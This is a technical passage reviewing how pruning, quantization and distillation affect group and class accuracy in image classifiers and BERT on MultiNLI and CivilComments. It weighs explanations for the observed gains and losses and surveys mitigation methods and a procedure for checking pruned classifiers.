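In their example, a classifier has an accuracy of 80%, with 90% recall on one class and 70% on the other. Pruning lowers all three figures by 20 percentage points. The balances change from +1/8 and −1/8 to +1/6 and −1/6, so the ratio of new to old balance is 4/3 for both classes. A ratio above 1 means that pruning has widened the relative difference, even though the gap in percentage points is unchanged here.

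Good and colleagues pruned image classifiers to between 50% and 98% sparsity, then fine-tuned them. They summarised each network by the slope of a straight line relating its classes' balances after pruning to those before. This slope is an average of the class ratios, weighted towards classes far from the overall accuracy. The table gives their results for magnitude pruning of a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten equally common classes.

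| Sparsity | Accuracy | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.3 | – |
| 50% | 89.7 | 0.93 |
| 75% | 89.3 | 0.95 |
| 90% | 88.1 | 1.06 |
| 95% | 85.8 | 1.24 |
| 98% | 78.7 | 1.79 |

Light pruning narrowed the differences between classes, but heavy pruning widened them. Rarity cannot explain the widening, because all ten classes were the same size. The widening began at different sparsities depending on the task and the network. On MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits, the slope was still below 1 at 90% sparsity. At high sparsity, the differences generally widened more in smaller networks.

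Accuracy can fall without widening the differences between classes. When Good and colleagues removed weights at random, accuracy at 50% sparsity dropped to 64.5%, but classes that had been weak before pruning were no longer consistently weak.

The narrowing under light pruning is small, and the extra training might cause some of it. A class with unusually low recall in one run may move back towards its typical level as training continues, even without pruning. Fine-tuning a dense network for the same extra time would show how much of the narrowing comes from pruning.

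### The ratio for BERT's worst group

The same calculation works for a group if its accuracy takes the place of recall. For MultiNLI at 80% sparsity, using the accuracies given earlier:

dense model: (64.06 − 82.58) / 82.58 = −0.224

pruned model: (40.34 − 74.32) / 74.32 = −0.457

intensification ratio = −0.457 / −0.224 = 2.04

Before pruning, BERT was 22% less accurate on its worst group than overall, and afterwards it was 46% less accurate. The table gives the ratios for all the MultiNLI versions and CivilComments, calculated from the accuracies that Gee and colleagues published.

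| Sparsity | MultiNLI, three labels | Contradiction or neutral | Contradiction or entailment | Entailment or neutral | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.48 | 0.88 |
| 40% | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 60% | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| 80% | 2.04 | 2.32 | 2.30 | 1.85 | 0.96 |

Good and colleagues designed the ratio for classes of equal size, and applying it to groups changes its meaning somewhat. The group version describes only the worst group, which may not be the same group before and after pruning, and the overall accuracy in the formula depends mostly on the large groups. The BERT ratios are therefore not directly comparable with the CIFAR-10 slopes, which summarise all ten classes.

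Three-label MultiNLI still follows the pattern of the image classifiers. The worst group's relative deficit shrinks under light pruning, returns to its original size at 60% sparsity and doubles at 80%. The lower average accuracy in the denominator accounts for little of the doubling, because the gap between average and worst-group accuracy grew from 18.5 to 34.0 points, which alone would multiply the deficit by 1.83.

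At 80% sparsity, the losses in the two-label versions ranged from 8 to 29 points, but the ratios were all between 1.85 and 2.32. Heavy pruning roughly doubled the relative deficit in each version, whether the dense model's gap was 3 points or 19. The misleading negation words may therefore have most of their effect before pruning, by creating the gap that pruning then enlarges. The four MultiNLI versions share most of their test examples, so this is weaker evidence than four separate datasets would give.

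The ratio becomes unreliable when the original gap is small. With entailment and neutral, the dense model's worst group was only 3.2 points below average, and the ratio falls from 1.48 to 0.72 between 20% and 60% sparsity. Good and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a class's recall was 0.04 points above accuracy before pruning and its ratio afterwards was −64.

On CivilComments the ratio stays below 1 throughout, possibly because 80% sparsity is still light pruning for this task. Average accuracy had fallen by only 0.6 points, and in the CIFAR-10 results the slope did not exceed 1 until accuracy had fallen by more than a point. If this explanation is right, the worst group should start to fall behind at higher sparsity.

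Results from the distilled model BERT-Tiny make this less likely. It has 4 million parameters, far fewer than the roughly 40 million that remain in BERT at 80% sparsity if the embedding table is not pruned. Its ratio relative to dense BERT is 3.14 on MultiNLI but 0.94 on CivilComments. Distillation differs from pruning, but even this large a reduction in size did not widen the worst group's relative deficit on CivilComments, the toxicity task.

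## Why light pruning can raise worst-group accuracy

At 40% sparsity, worst-group accuracy was 3.2 points higher than the dense model's on MultiNLI and 6.0 points higher on CivilComments. Good and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect of light pruning in image classifiers. A network with fewer weights may memorise less of its training data. Pruning may also make the classifier more likely to predict a rare label, or the gain may come mostly from the training that follows pruning. The differences may also be due to chance.

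### Less memorising

Gee and colleagues suggest that BERT easily overfits CivilComments, meaning that it learns quirks of the training comments that do not carry over to new ones. A smaller network would have less capacity to do this. Their results for distilled models on CivilComments are consistent with this explanation. BERT-Mini, which has 11 million parameters, scored 56.5% on the worst group, compared with 52.2% for dense BERT. On MultiNLI, however, BERT-Mini did far worse than dense BERT.

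Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, explain how memorising could hurt a small group. In their simulation, each of 3,000 training examples has a shortcut feature and a core feature. The shortcut feature has almost no noise but indicates the wrong label in 10% of cases. The core feature reflects the true label but is noisy enough that, used alone, it would give the wrong label for about 16% of examples.

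A network large enough to fit every training example can do so by using the shortcut and memorising the 300 exceptions, or by using the core feature and memorising about 480. Sagawa and colleagues argue that training favours the solution that requires less memorisation, which here is the shortcut. The network then fits the rare training examples perfectly but fails on new ones like them. If half the examples went against the shortcut, there would be 1,500 exceptions, and using the core feature would require less memorisation. In Sagawa and colleagues' simulations, large networks no longer lowered worst-group accuracy once the groups were equal in size.

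A small network cannot memorise the exceptions, but it avoids the shortcut only if training penalises mistakes on them heavily enough. Sagawa and colleagues increased this penalty by giving every group equal weight in the training loss. With this weighting, the worst group's error on photographs of faces was 25.6% for the smallest network and over 60% for the largest. With ordinary training, it was above 50% at every size. Gee and colleagues used ordinary training, so this theory gives little reason to expect pruning to raise worst-group accuracy in their experiments.

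The theory also fits CivilComments poorly. Only 16% of the training comments that mention an identity are toxic, so a classifier using only the presence or absence of an identity mention would be most accurate if it labelled every comment non-toxic. The classifier therefore has no strong shortcut to follow while memorising the exceptions.

Experiments with BERT models of different sizes suggest the same for MultiNLI. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied the depth and width of pretrained BERT and trained each version in the ordinary way for 20 passes over the data. Larger models were more accurate on the worst MultiNLI group. The study did not include CivilComments.

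LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, tested both datasets with five sizes of BERT, from 4 million to 109 million parameters. On MultiNLI, larger models again did better. On CivilComments, where non-toxic comments outnumber toxic ones almost eight to one, the result depended on how they handled this imbalance. Larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy when the imbalance was corrected well, but equal or lower accuracy when it was corrected badly or left alone. A large network is therefore not a problem in itself on CivilComments, and the shortage of toxic examples seems to matter more.

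LaBonte and colleagues also found direct signs of overfitting. When they repeated toxic comments so that BERT saw them as often as non-toxic ones, worst-group accuracy collapsed as training went on. Gee and colleagues did not repeat comments, and they trained for at most five passes over the data, compared with 20 for LaBonte and colleagues.

Lost capacity also doesn't easily explain the pattern across sparsities. If it were the cause, we would expect the gain to build up gradually. If the weights follow a normal distribution, the smallest 20% account for only 0.4% of the sum of squared weights. Removing them should barely limit what BERT can memorise, yet it brought 4.9 of the 6.0 points gained on CivilComments. Removing attention heads on the same dataset gave the largest gain at 20%, and the gain shrank with every further cut.

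Image classifiers also seem to need much heavier pruning before they memorise less. In *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022) gave some training images random wrong labels, which a network can fit only by memorising them. A 20-layer network that kept more than 10% of its weights fitted these images slightly better than the dense network, and fitted them less well only at higher sparsity. BERT may behave differently, but 20% to 40% sparsity is far below that range.

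### A shift towards the rare label

If pruning raised BERT's toxicity scores a little, more comments would pass the usual threshold of 0.5. The classifier would catch more toxic comments but also flag more harmless ones, without getting better at telling the two apart.

The CivilComments totals are consistent with this, because combined accuracy on the groups other than the worst fell at 40% sparsity. If both toxic groups gained 6.0 points, the classifier would catch about 920 more toxic comments. Since it made about 290 more mistakes overall, it would also flag about 1,210 more non-toxic comments, which is only 1.0% of those in the test set.

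Of the roughly 2,130 comments that switched to "toxic" in this example, 43% are toxic. If BERT's probabilities were accurate, about 43% of comments with scores between about 0.36 and 0.50 would be toxic. Lowering the dense model's threshold from 0.50 to 0.36 could therefore produce a similar result without removing any weights.

Menon, Rawat and Kumar, in *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation*, found that such shifts can account for much of a rare group's error. They trained image classifiers in the ordinary way and found that the scores of rare groups were consistently displaced, although the network's internal representations separated the groups reasonably well. They then replaced the common threshold with

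predict the positive label if score(x) > t_a(x)

where a(x) is the attribute of example x and t_a(x) is a threshold for that attribute, chosen on validation data. This correction was competitive with methods that change the training. Retraining only the final classification layer also worked, and with either correction larger networks could do better on the worst group. Pruning does not choose thresholds by attribute, so at best it would apply a cruder version of the same correction by accident.

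Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, provide more direct evidence that making BERT predict "toxic" more often can produce a gain of this size. They sampled the labels equally often during training and did not prune the network. Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments rose from 61.3% to 67.5%. On MultiNLI, where the labels are already balanced, it hardly changed (67.6% to 68.0%).

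Balancing the labels by discarding non-toxic comments instead reduced worst-group accuracy on CivilComments to 51.2%. This method removes 87% of the non-toxic training comments, which could harm the classifier in several ways. For example, the classifier may have flagged so many harmless comments that a non-toxic group became the one with the lowest accuracy.

The distilled models show the same trade-off as the example above. Gee and colleagues report that most of them improved on both toxic groups of CivilComments. But every distilled model had lower average accuracy than dense BERT, so those that improved on both toxic groups must have lost accuracy on at least one non-toxic group. These results therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that compression "may improve performance across all subgroups".

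These totals do not prove that pruning shifted the threshold. They could also arise if the pruned network ranked the comments differently, for instance by getting better at one kind of toxic comment and worse at another. The worst group may also be "toxic, with identity" rather than "toxic, no identity", the group suggested by the training counts. In *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer*, dense BERT scored 56.3% on "toxic, with identity" and 69.4% on "toxic, no identity". If "toxic, with identity" was also the worst group for Gee and colleagues, it gained about 550 correctly classified comments at 40% sparsity, while the other groups lost about 850. Some of those 850 could be toxic comments without identity words, and a simple shift towards "toxic" would not cause those losses.

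The explanation works less well for MultiNLI, which has no rare label. Pruning would have to make the classifier less likely to predict "contradiction". That would fit the two-label results at 20% and 40% sparsity, where the worst group gained more than a point only when the labels were contradiction and neutral. But at 40% sparsity the three-label classifier made about 915 more mistakes overall, while getting about 37 more examples right in its worst group. A small change of threshold should cause far fewer extra mistakes for that gain, so most of the lost accuracy must have another cause.

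### Training after pruning

Pruned networks usually get a second round of training that dense baselines often lack. The clearest evidence that this training affects worst-group accuracy comes from quantized models, which store weights at lower precision. Only quantization-aware training lets the network adapt to the rounding. The table gives the accuracies Gee and colleagues measured, in percent.

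| Version of BERT | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group | MultiNLI, average | MultiNLI, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 92.96 | 52.22 | 82.58 | 64.06 |
| Dynamic quantization | 92.48 | 36.96 | 76.74 | 58.48 |
| Static quantization | 92.40 | 35.16 | 77.98 | 57.64 |
| Quantization-aware training | 92.50 | 60.24 | 79.44 | 57.26 |

All three quantized models store their weights in the same 8-bit format, so the amount of information in the weights cannot explain the 25-point difference on CivilComments between static quantization and quantization-aware training. Quantization-aware training beat dense BERT by 8 points, a larger margin than any pruned model achieved.

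Part of the 25-point difference may come from a shift in the threshold. Static quantization lowered worst-group accuracy so much that accuracy for another group must have risen, by the same arithmetic as for dynamic quantization. This would happen if rounding made the network label fewer comments toxic. Training could correct or reverse such a shift.

On MultiNLI, by contrast, quantization-aware training gave the highest average accuracy of the three methods and the lowest worst-group accuracy, though the three worst-group figures are close. Training that accounts for compression does not reliably help the worst group, so it is a weak explanation for the MultiNLI gain at 40% sparsity.

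Jin and colleagues ran a control on images that the BERT experiments lack, in which a dense network gets the same extra training as the pruned ones. They followed a pruning method that repeatedly removes weights and restarts the learning-rate schedule, but they removed no weights. For one network, VGG-16, the dense version matched the test accuracy of the pruned versions at every sparsity up to 99%, so the improvement that seemed to come from pruning had come from the longer training.

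When some training labels were randomly wrong, networks pruned to their best sparsity beat ordinarily trained dense networks on 11 of 13 benchmarks. Jin and colleagues conclude that longer training and fewer weights both contributed. CivilComments probably contains doubtful labels too, because crowdworkers often disagree about toxicity. However, the experiments measured average accuracy, so they are not direct evidence about the worst group.

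Dense BERT can reach the pruned models' worst-group accuracy through changes in training alone. Idrissi and colleagues' dense models scored 67.6% on the worst MultiNLI group and 61.3% on the worst CivilComments group, compared with 67.3% and 58.3% for Gee and colleagues' best pruned models. Idrissi and colleagues trained for up to seven epochs, tuned the learning rate and other settings, and kept the version with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data.

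When they selected by average validation accuracy instead, the worst-group accuracy of ordinarily trained models fell by an average of 15.6 points across four datasets, two of them image datasets. Early stopping could therefore have shifted Gee and colleagues' worst-group accuracies by several points if the pruned and dense networks stopped training at different stages of learning.

### Chance differences between runs

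Idrissi and colleagues ran dense BERT five times and, unlike Gee and colleagues, published the spread. The standard deviations were 1.2 points on MultiNLI and 2.0 on CivilComments. For two five-run averages with standard deviation SD,

standard error of the difference = SD × √(2/5)

This gives 0.8 points on MultiNLI and 1.3 on CivilComments. The gains at 40% sparsity are at least four times as large, at 3.2 and 6.0 points. The wider spread in *WILDS*, 3.6 points, would make the CivilComments gain less certain.

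The CivilComments gain also appears across methods. Gee and colleagues tested 16 versions of BERT with fewer or less precise Transformer weights, not counting the two forms of quantization without further training. Fifteen had higher worst-group accuracy than dense BERT. All these comparisons use the same five dense runs, but the vocabulary experiments suggest that worst-group accuracy in those runs was not unusually low.

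Chance is a more plausible explanation for the gain on MultiNLI. The worst group has about 1,100 test examples, so sampling error adds roughly another point of uncertainty. The 3.2-point gain is then about 2.6 standard errors, but because it is the largest of four changes, it is weaker evidence than the same gain in a single planned comparison. In the two-label versions, the six changes at 20% and 40% sparsity range from −2.2 to +1.7 points and average 0.1. Removing 20% to 60% of the attention heads lowered three-label worst-group accuracy by about 3 points. If light pruning does help the worst MultiNLI group, the benefit does not extend to these closely related experiments.

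Ordinary training can also change accuracy on small parts of a dataset by several points. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) measured accuracy for each class in an image network. Fine-tuning without pruning changed the class accuracies with a standard deviation of 5.3 points, and pruning to 70% sparsity changed them by a further 5.7. Much of this is measurement noise, since each class had only 50 test images, but a comparison with the original dense network would have made the whole change look like an effect of pruning.

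### An experiment to separate the explanations

A suitable experiment would compare three kinds of BERT model on each dataset: a dense model with standard training, pruned models at 20% and 40% sparsity, and a dense model with the same additional training as the pruned ones. This last model would use the same learning-rate schedule and stopping rule as the pruned models and differ from them only in keeping all its weights.

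The researchers would then use validation data to set each model's threshold on CivilComments so that all models flag the same share of comments. On MultiNLI, they could add a constant to each label's score until every model predicts the three labels equally often. They would report group accuracies before and after these adjustments, on both training and test data.

| Explanation | Dense model with extra training | Pruned model after matching thresholds | Further evidence |
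|---|---|---|---|
| Less memorising | No gain | Gain remains | The pruned model fits rare training examples less well |
| Shift towards the rare label | Gain only if the training causes the shift | Gain disappears | Before matching, both toxic groups gain and non-toxic groups lose |
| Extra training | About the same gain as after pruning | Gain remains unless training works by shifting the threshold | The gain depends on the length of training, not on sparsity |
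| Chance | No consistent gain | No consistent gain | The gain shrinks towards zero as seeds are added |

More than one explanation could be right. For example, if the dense model with extra training gains as much as the pruned one, and matching the thresholds removes both gains, then the extra training made both models predict "toxic" more often. In that case, an engineer could get the same benefit by lowering the original dense model's threshold.

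Five seeds would probably be too few. To measure a difference between two models with a standard error of 1 point, researchers need about 8 seeds per model if the standard deviation across seeds is 2.0 points, and about 26 if it is 3.6. They should also publish every group's accuracy for every seed, to show whether one toxic group gained or both did.

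## Checking and protecting group accuracy when pruning

An engineer can try to protect a small group without knowing which explanation of the pruning results is right. Researchers have tried changing the training loss, the training targets, the learning rate and the text that guides pruning. Some of these methods need group labels, which record the group each training example belongs to. Only two have results for pruned BERT.

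| Method | What it needs besides ordinary labels | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Training for the worst case | Nothing | Small text networks |
| Discounting a known shortcut | A named shortcut | BERT |
| Softer targets for easy examples | Five pruned copies of the network | BERT |
| Equalising loss across groups | Group labels | Image networks |
| Limiting each group's accuracy loss | Group labels and the dense model's group accuracies | Image networks |
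| Balancing the text that guides pruning | Text sorted by group | Large language models |
| A larger learning rate | Nothing | Image networks and synthetic data |

### Training for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation replaces the average training loss with the highest weighted average over a range of example weights:

minimise over θ: the maximum over q in Q of Σ q_i × loss_i

The weights q_i add up to 1, and Q contains every set of weights within a fixed distance of equal weighting. Maximizing over Q puts more weight on examples with high loss, which should include many from groups the model classifies poorly. It also puts more weight on examples with wrong labels.

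Hansen and Søgaard used this loss to train the small networks in their iterative pruning experiments. Disparity between groups rose more slowly with pruning in 8 of 16 settings and faster in the other 8, and the overall effect was not significant (p about 0.18). The decreases in slope were larger than the increases, so the average slope of disparity fell from 0.43 to 0.22. On CivilComments with one threshold per layer, the slope fell from 0.497 to 0.089 for the feed-forward network but rose from 0.823 to 1.335 for the LSTM. Even a flat slope would not prove that the weakest group did well, because the gap between groups could be equally large at every sparsity.

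### Discounting a known shortcut

Liu, Meng and colleagues reduced the benefit that BERT gets from following a shortcut they had identified in advance. They first trained a small linear classifier, the bias model, on features of the shortcut alone. For MultiNLI and QQP, these features describe the word overlap between the two texts. Product-of-experts training then combines the bias model's probabilities p_b with BERT's probabilities p_m:

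loss = −log [softmax(log p_m + log p_b) for the correct label]

This amounts to multiplying the two probabilities for each label and rescaling the products so that they add up to 1.

The same method could in principle target negation. Suppose a bias model's only input is whether a MultiNLI hypothesis contains a negation word. When one is present, the model would assign 76% to contradiction, 14% to neutral and 10% to entailment, based on the training counts. If BERT assigns 40%, 40% and 20% to those classes in the same order, the combined probabilities are 80%, 15% and 5%.

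| Correct label | Ordinary loss | Product-of-experts loss |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| Neutral | 0.92 | 1.91 |

The neutral example, where the shortcut fails, now has almost nine times the loss of the contradiction example. After training, the engineer discards the bias model and uses BERT alone.

Liu, Meng and colleagues tested word overlap and the wording of FEVER claims, but not negation. An ordinarily trained BERT did better on the shortcut-breaking test sets when pruned with this loss than with the ordinary loss. Between 20% and 70% sparsity, the model pruned with this loss also kept more than 95% of dense BERT's performance on the ordinary development sets. Results at 90% sparsity were poor.

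Dense BERT also improved on the shortcut-breaking sets when trained with the product-of-experts loss. Pruning that model to as much as 70% sparsity left its scores about the same, so the benefit seems to come from the loss rather than from pruning. In one experiment, Liu, Meng and colleagues used the loss to choose which weights to keep, reset those weights to their pretrained values and fine-tuned again. Most of these networks did clearly better on the shortcut-breaking sets when the final fine-tuning also used this loss instead of the ordinary one.

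### Softer targets for easy examples

Du and colleagues developed a method that requires neither group labels nor a named shortcut. They assume that BERT can classify an example by a shortcut if its loss hardly changes as the network loses weights. The method discourages overconfidence on such examples:

1. Prune BERT to five sparsity levels between 20% and 85%, and calculate the variance v_i of the five losses on each training example.
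2. Convert the variance to a difficulty score between α and 1:

   d_i = α + (1 − α) × (v_i − v_min) / (v_max − v_min)

3. Fine-tune a dense BERT as the teacher, and soften the probability p_ij that it gives to label j on example i:

   s_ij = p_ij^d_i / Σ_k p_ik^d_i

4. While pruning, train the network to match both the softened probabilities and the correct labels, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 in the loss.

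For MultiNLI, Du and colleagues set α to 0.5. If the teacher gives the three labels 95%, 3% and 2% on the easiest example, the softened targets are 76%, 13% and 11%. On the hardest example, where d_i is 1, the targets equal the teacher's original probabilities.

The table compares this method with simpler ones at 40% sparsity. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently. Just Train Twice gives more weight to examples that a first model got wrong.

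| Training | MultiNLI | HANS | FEVER Symmetric 1 | PAWS (QQP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, ordinary | 84.2 | 59.8 | 58.9 | 34.7 |
| Pruned, ordinary | 84.0 | 54.7 | 57.2 | 32.4 |
| Pruned, matching the teacher | 84.1 | 56.2 | 58.4 | 33.2 |
| Pruned, equal softening for all examples | 84.2 | 56.5 | 60.7 | 33.8 |
| Pruned, focal loss | 84.0 | 56.7 | 59.4 | 32.1 |
| Pruned, Just Train Twice | 83.8 | 56.3 | 58.1 | 33.7 |
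| Pruned, softening by difficulty | 84.2 | 58.6 | 61.9 | 34.3 |

Softening by difficulty recovers 3.9 of the 5.1 points that ordinary pruning lost on HANS. Matching the teacher without softening recovers 1.5 points, so only part of the gain comes from the difficulty scores. These figures are averages of three runs. If HANS scores vary as much as they did for BERT-large, the 3.9-point gain is about twice its standard error, and the 2.1-point advantage over equal softening is about the size of its standard error.

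Accuracy rose from 74.9% to 75.9% on the hard subset of MultiNLI and fell from 91.0% to 90.3% on the easy subset. Du and colleagues did not measure accuracy on the six negation groups. Their difficulty score could also miss some of the examples that most need protection. If all five pruned networks get an example equally wrong, its variance is low and it counts as easy.

### Equalising the loss across groups

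With group labels, training can target differences between groups directly. Tran and colleagues proposed such a method to go with their theorem about unequal damage. In its full form, it requires every group to have the same gradient norm and the same largest curvature as the whole dataset. Calculating these at every step made training more than ten times slower, so they used a simpler requirement in most experiments:

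minimise J(θ) subject to J_G(θ) = J(θ) for every group G

Here J is the average loss and J_G is the loss on group G. Training adds a penalty for each group whose loss differs from the average, and adjusts the penalty strengths as it goes.

All the tests used images. In one, a small network classified faces by ethnicity, and the groups were age ranges. The table compares ordinary pruning with applying the penalty after pruning. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group accuracy, in percentage points.

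| Weights removed | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, penalty | Gap, ordinary | Gap, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54.6 | 53.8 | 17.9 | 17.2 |
| 50% | 54.5 | 53.2 | 18.6 | 16.1 |
| 70% | 52.9 | 49.7 | 15.2 | 16.3 |
| 90% | 55.9 | 47.2 | 13.4 | 5.0 |

At 90% sparsity, the penalty shrinks the gap between the best and worst groups by 8.4 points but lowers average accuracy by 8.7 points. The best group must have lost accuracy, because it scored at least 55.9% (the average) without the penalty and at most 52.2% with it (the 47.2% average plus the 5.0-point gap). The worst group scored at least 42.5% without the penalty and at most 47.2% with it, so it gained at most 4.7 points and may have gained nothing. A smaller gap therefore doesn't by itself show that a method protected the worst group.

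### Limiting each group's loss relative to the average

Equal losses are a demanding goal for a model that served some groups badly before pruning. Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Act*, instead tried to prevent pruning from hurting any group much more than average. They define

accuracy gap of group g = dense accuracy on g − pruned accuracy on g

excess gap of group g = accuracy gap of g − accuracy gap over all examples

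and require every excess gap to be at most a chosen tolerance ε. For BERT on MultiNLI, the worst group's excess gap was slightly below zero at 60% sparsity and about 15 points at 80%. With a tolerance of 2 points, these figures would pass at 60% and fail at 80%. The dense model's own gap between average and worst-group accuracy would not count as a failure, because it existed before pruning.

To enforce the limit, training gives each group a multiplier λ_g, which starts at zero. At each step,

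λ_g ← max(0, λ_g + η × (excess gap of g − ε))

where η sets the size of the adjustment. The multiplier grows while a group exceeds the tolerance, which increases that group's influence on the training loss. The weight updates use differences in loss in place of differences in accuracy, because accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient.

Rare groups make the excess gap hard to estimate during training. About four in five batches of 32 MultiNLI examples would contain no "entailment, with negation" example. Hashemizadeh and colleagues therefore store the network's most recent predictions for each group and estimate accuracy from those. This adds almost no computing time.

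They tested it on images, using gradual magnitude pruning. The table gives the largest excess gap of any group, in points, with ordinary fine-tuning and with the limit.

| Task and sparsity | Tolerance | Training, ordinary | Training, limited | Test, ordinary | Test, limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, 99% | 2 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| UTKFace, 90% | 3 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| UTKFace, 92.5% | 3 | 30.7 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
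| CIFAR-100, 92.5% | 2 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 13.8 |

The limit held on the training data in every case, but not reliably on test data. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, the largest excess gap on test images was almost seven times the tolerance. Hashemizadeh and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they compared, including their own, reliably prevented unequal accuracy losses between groups on new data.

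Some of the 13.8 points is probably noise, since each CIFAR-100 class has only 100 test images. If pruning switches the network's answers between right and wrong on 20% of a class's images, the change in that class's accuracy has a standard error of about 4.5 points. Even if pruning affected every class equally, the largest of 100 such errors would average about 11 points.

The problem could be worse for BERT. Sagawa and colleagues found that BERT can fit almost every training example in every MultiNLI group and still fail on many new examples from the worst group. If the dense and pruned networks both fit the training data this well, every excess gap on that data is close to zero and the limit has no effect. Applying the limit to separate labelled data might work better, but the engineer would then need other data for the final test.

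Choosing when to stop training by overall accuracy increased the excess gap. In all four settings in the table, the version of the ordinarily fine-tuned network with the best overall test accuracy had a larger excess gap than the final version. On UTKFace at 90% sparsity, the excess gap on test data was 6.9 points for the most accurate version and 3.1 points for the final one, although the 6.9-point figure varied widely between seeds.

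### Measuring groups separately in large language models

Unlike magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT use calibration text to choose which weights to remove, so the mix of text can affect which groups lose the most accuracy. Zhang studied this with four kinds of text: general writing, rare code, rare knowledge and safety-related material.

You cannot tell how much damage the worst group suffers from a score averaged over the groups. Suppose removing one candidate would cause damage of 4, 0, 0 and 0 to four groups, and removing another would cause 1, 1, 1 and 1. Both average 1, but the worst group's damage is 4 in the first case and 1 in the second. With G groups, the worst group's damage can be up to G times the average.

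Calibrating on equal amounts of text from each group reduced the worst group's relative rise in perplexity by 21.7% for Wanda and 31.5% for SparseGPT, compared with calibrating on general web text. Because these figures are based on perplexity, they do not convert to points of classification accuracy.

Scores calculated separately for each group helped distinguish severe damage from mild damage. Across 32 combinations of pruning method, sparsity and calibration text, their rank correlation with the worst group's measured damage was 0.92. Among SparseGPT models at the same sparsity, the correlation was only 0.4, based on four models at each sparsity level. In another test, a more elaborate score predicted improvements of about 16%, but the model chosen with it was 6.0% and 7.7% worse than two alternatives. Zhang concludes that such scores can suggest candidates, but choosing between them requires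 measuring the complete pruned models.

### Larger learning rates

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may affect both how much a network relies on shortcuts and how well it performs after pruning. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested different rates in image networks and on synthetic data. Higher rates generally reduced reliance on shortcuts and improved performance after pruning, up to the point where training became unstable.

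In one experiment, a ResNet18 network learned to recognise handwritten digits whose colour usually indicated the digit. Depending on the learning rate, its accuracy on test images without this clue ranged from 68% to 92%. After pruning, the network kept between 25% and 77% of that accuracy, averaged over pruning levels from 10% to 90%. With celebrity photographs and a larger network, worst-group accuracy ranged from 41% to 48%. The pruning in these experiments mostly removed whole neurons or filters.

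The proposed explanation is that large steps make a network's scores grow quickly while it still relies on the shortcut. Suppose there are two labels, the shortcut fails on one example in 40, and the network always follows it with a score margin of 1. The loss is 1.31 on each exception and 0.31 on each of the rest, so the exceptions account for about 10% of the total loss. If the margin grows to 5, the losses become 5.01 and 0.007, and the exceptions account for 95%. Training then concentrates on the exceptions, as it would if they had more weight in the loss.

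No one seems to have tested how learning rate affects group accuracy in a pruned BERT. Liu, Meng and colleagues used a learning rate 2.5 times that of Du and colleagues and found small gains on HANS, where Du and colleagues found losses. That fits the theory, but the two experiments also differed in training length. Engineers usually try several learning rates anyway, so testing the effect takes little extra work.

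### A procedure for checking a pruned classifier

None of these methods guarantees group accuracy on new text, so an engineer still has to measure it. The following procedure applies to all of them and to ordinary pruning.

1. **Define the groups and the acceptable loss before pruning.** For example, the rule might be that no group may lose more than 3 points. Count the test examples in each group. If pruning changes whether the classifier is right on 10% of a group, measuring the change in accuracy with a standard error of 1 point takes about 1,000 examples.

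2. **Train a dense model for comparison.** Give it the same number of passes, learning-rate schedule and stopping rule as the pruned models, including any training after pruning. Use several seeds for each.

3. **Measure every group at every sparsity.** Record each group's accuracy for each seed, because the worst-group figure can hide a large loss in another group. For a toxicity classifier, report toxic and non-toxic comments separately for each identity, so that missed toxicity and false alarms are both visible. For an inference classifier, add a shortcut-breaking test set such as HANS.

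4. **Give an interval for each change.** Compare the dense and pruned models example by example, and resample both seeds and examples. For example, a 2-point loss in "neutral, with negation" with a standard error of 0.9 points has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 3.8 points, which would not establish that the loss is below a limit of 3 points. If pruning changes whether the classifier is right on 10% of a group of 25, the interval would extend about 12 points either way, so the engineer would need more examples.

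5. **Add sparsity levels where accuracy starts to fall.** Steps of 20 points are enough for a first pass. For BERT on MultiNLI, where the collapse came between 60% and 80% sparsity, the next levels to test would be 65%, 70% and 75%. With five seeds, that means 15 more pruned models.

6. **Choose the model on validation data and confirm the choice on untouched test data.** When Zhang compared ten pruned versions of a language model, the winner looked 4.9% better than its reference on the data used for selection and was 2.8% worse on new data. If the chosen classifier exceeds the limit on the final test, the engineer should return to a lower sparsity and confirm that model on fresh examples.
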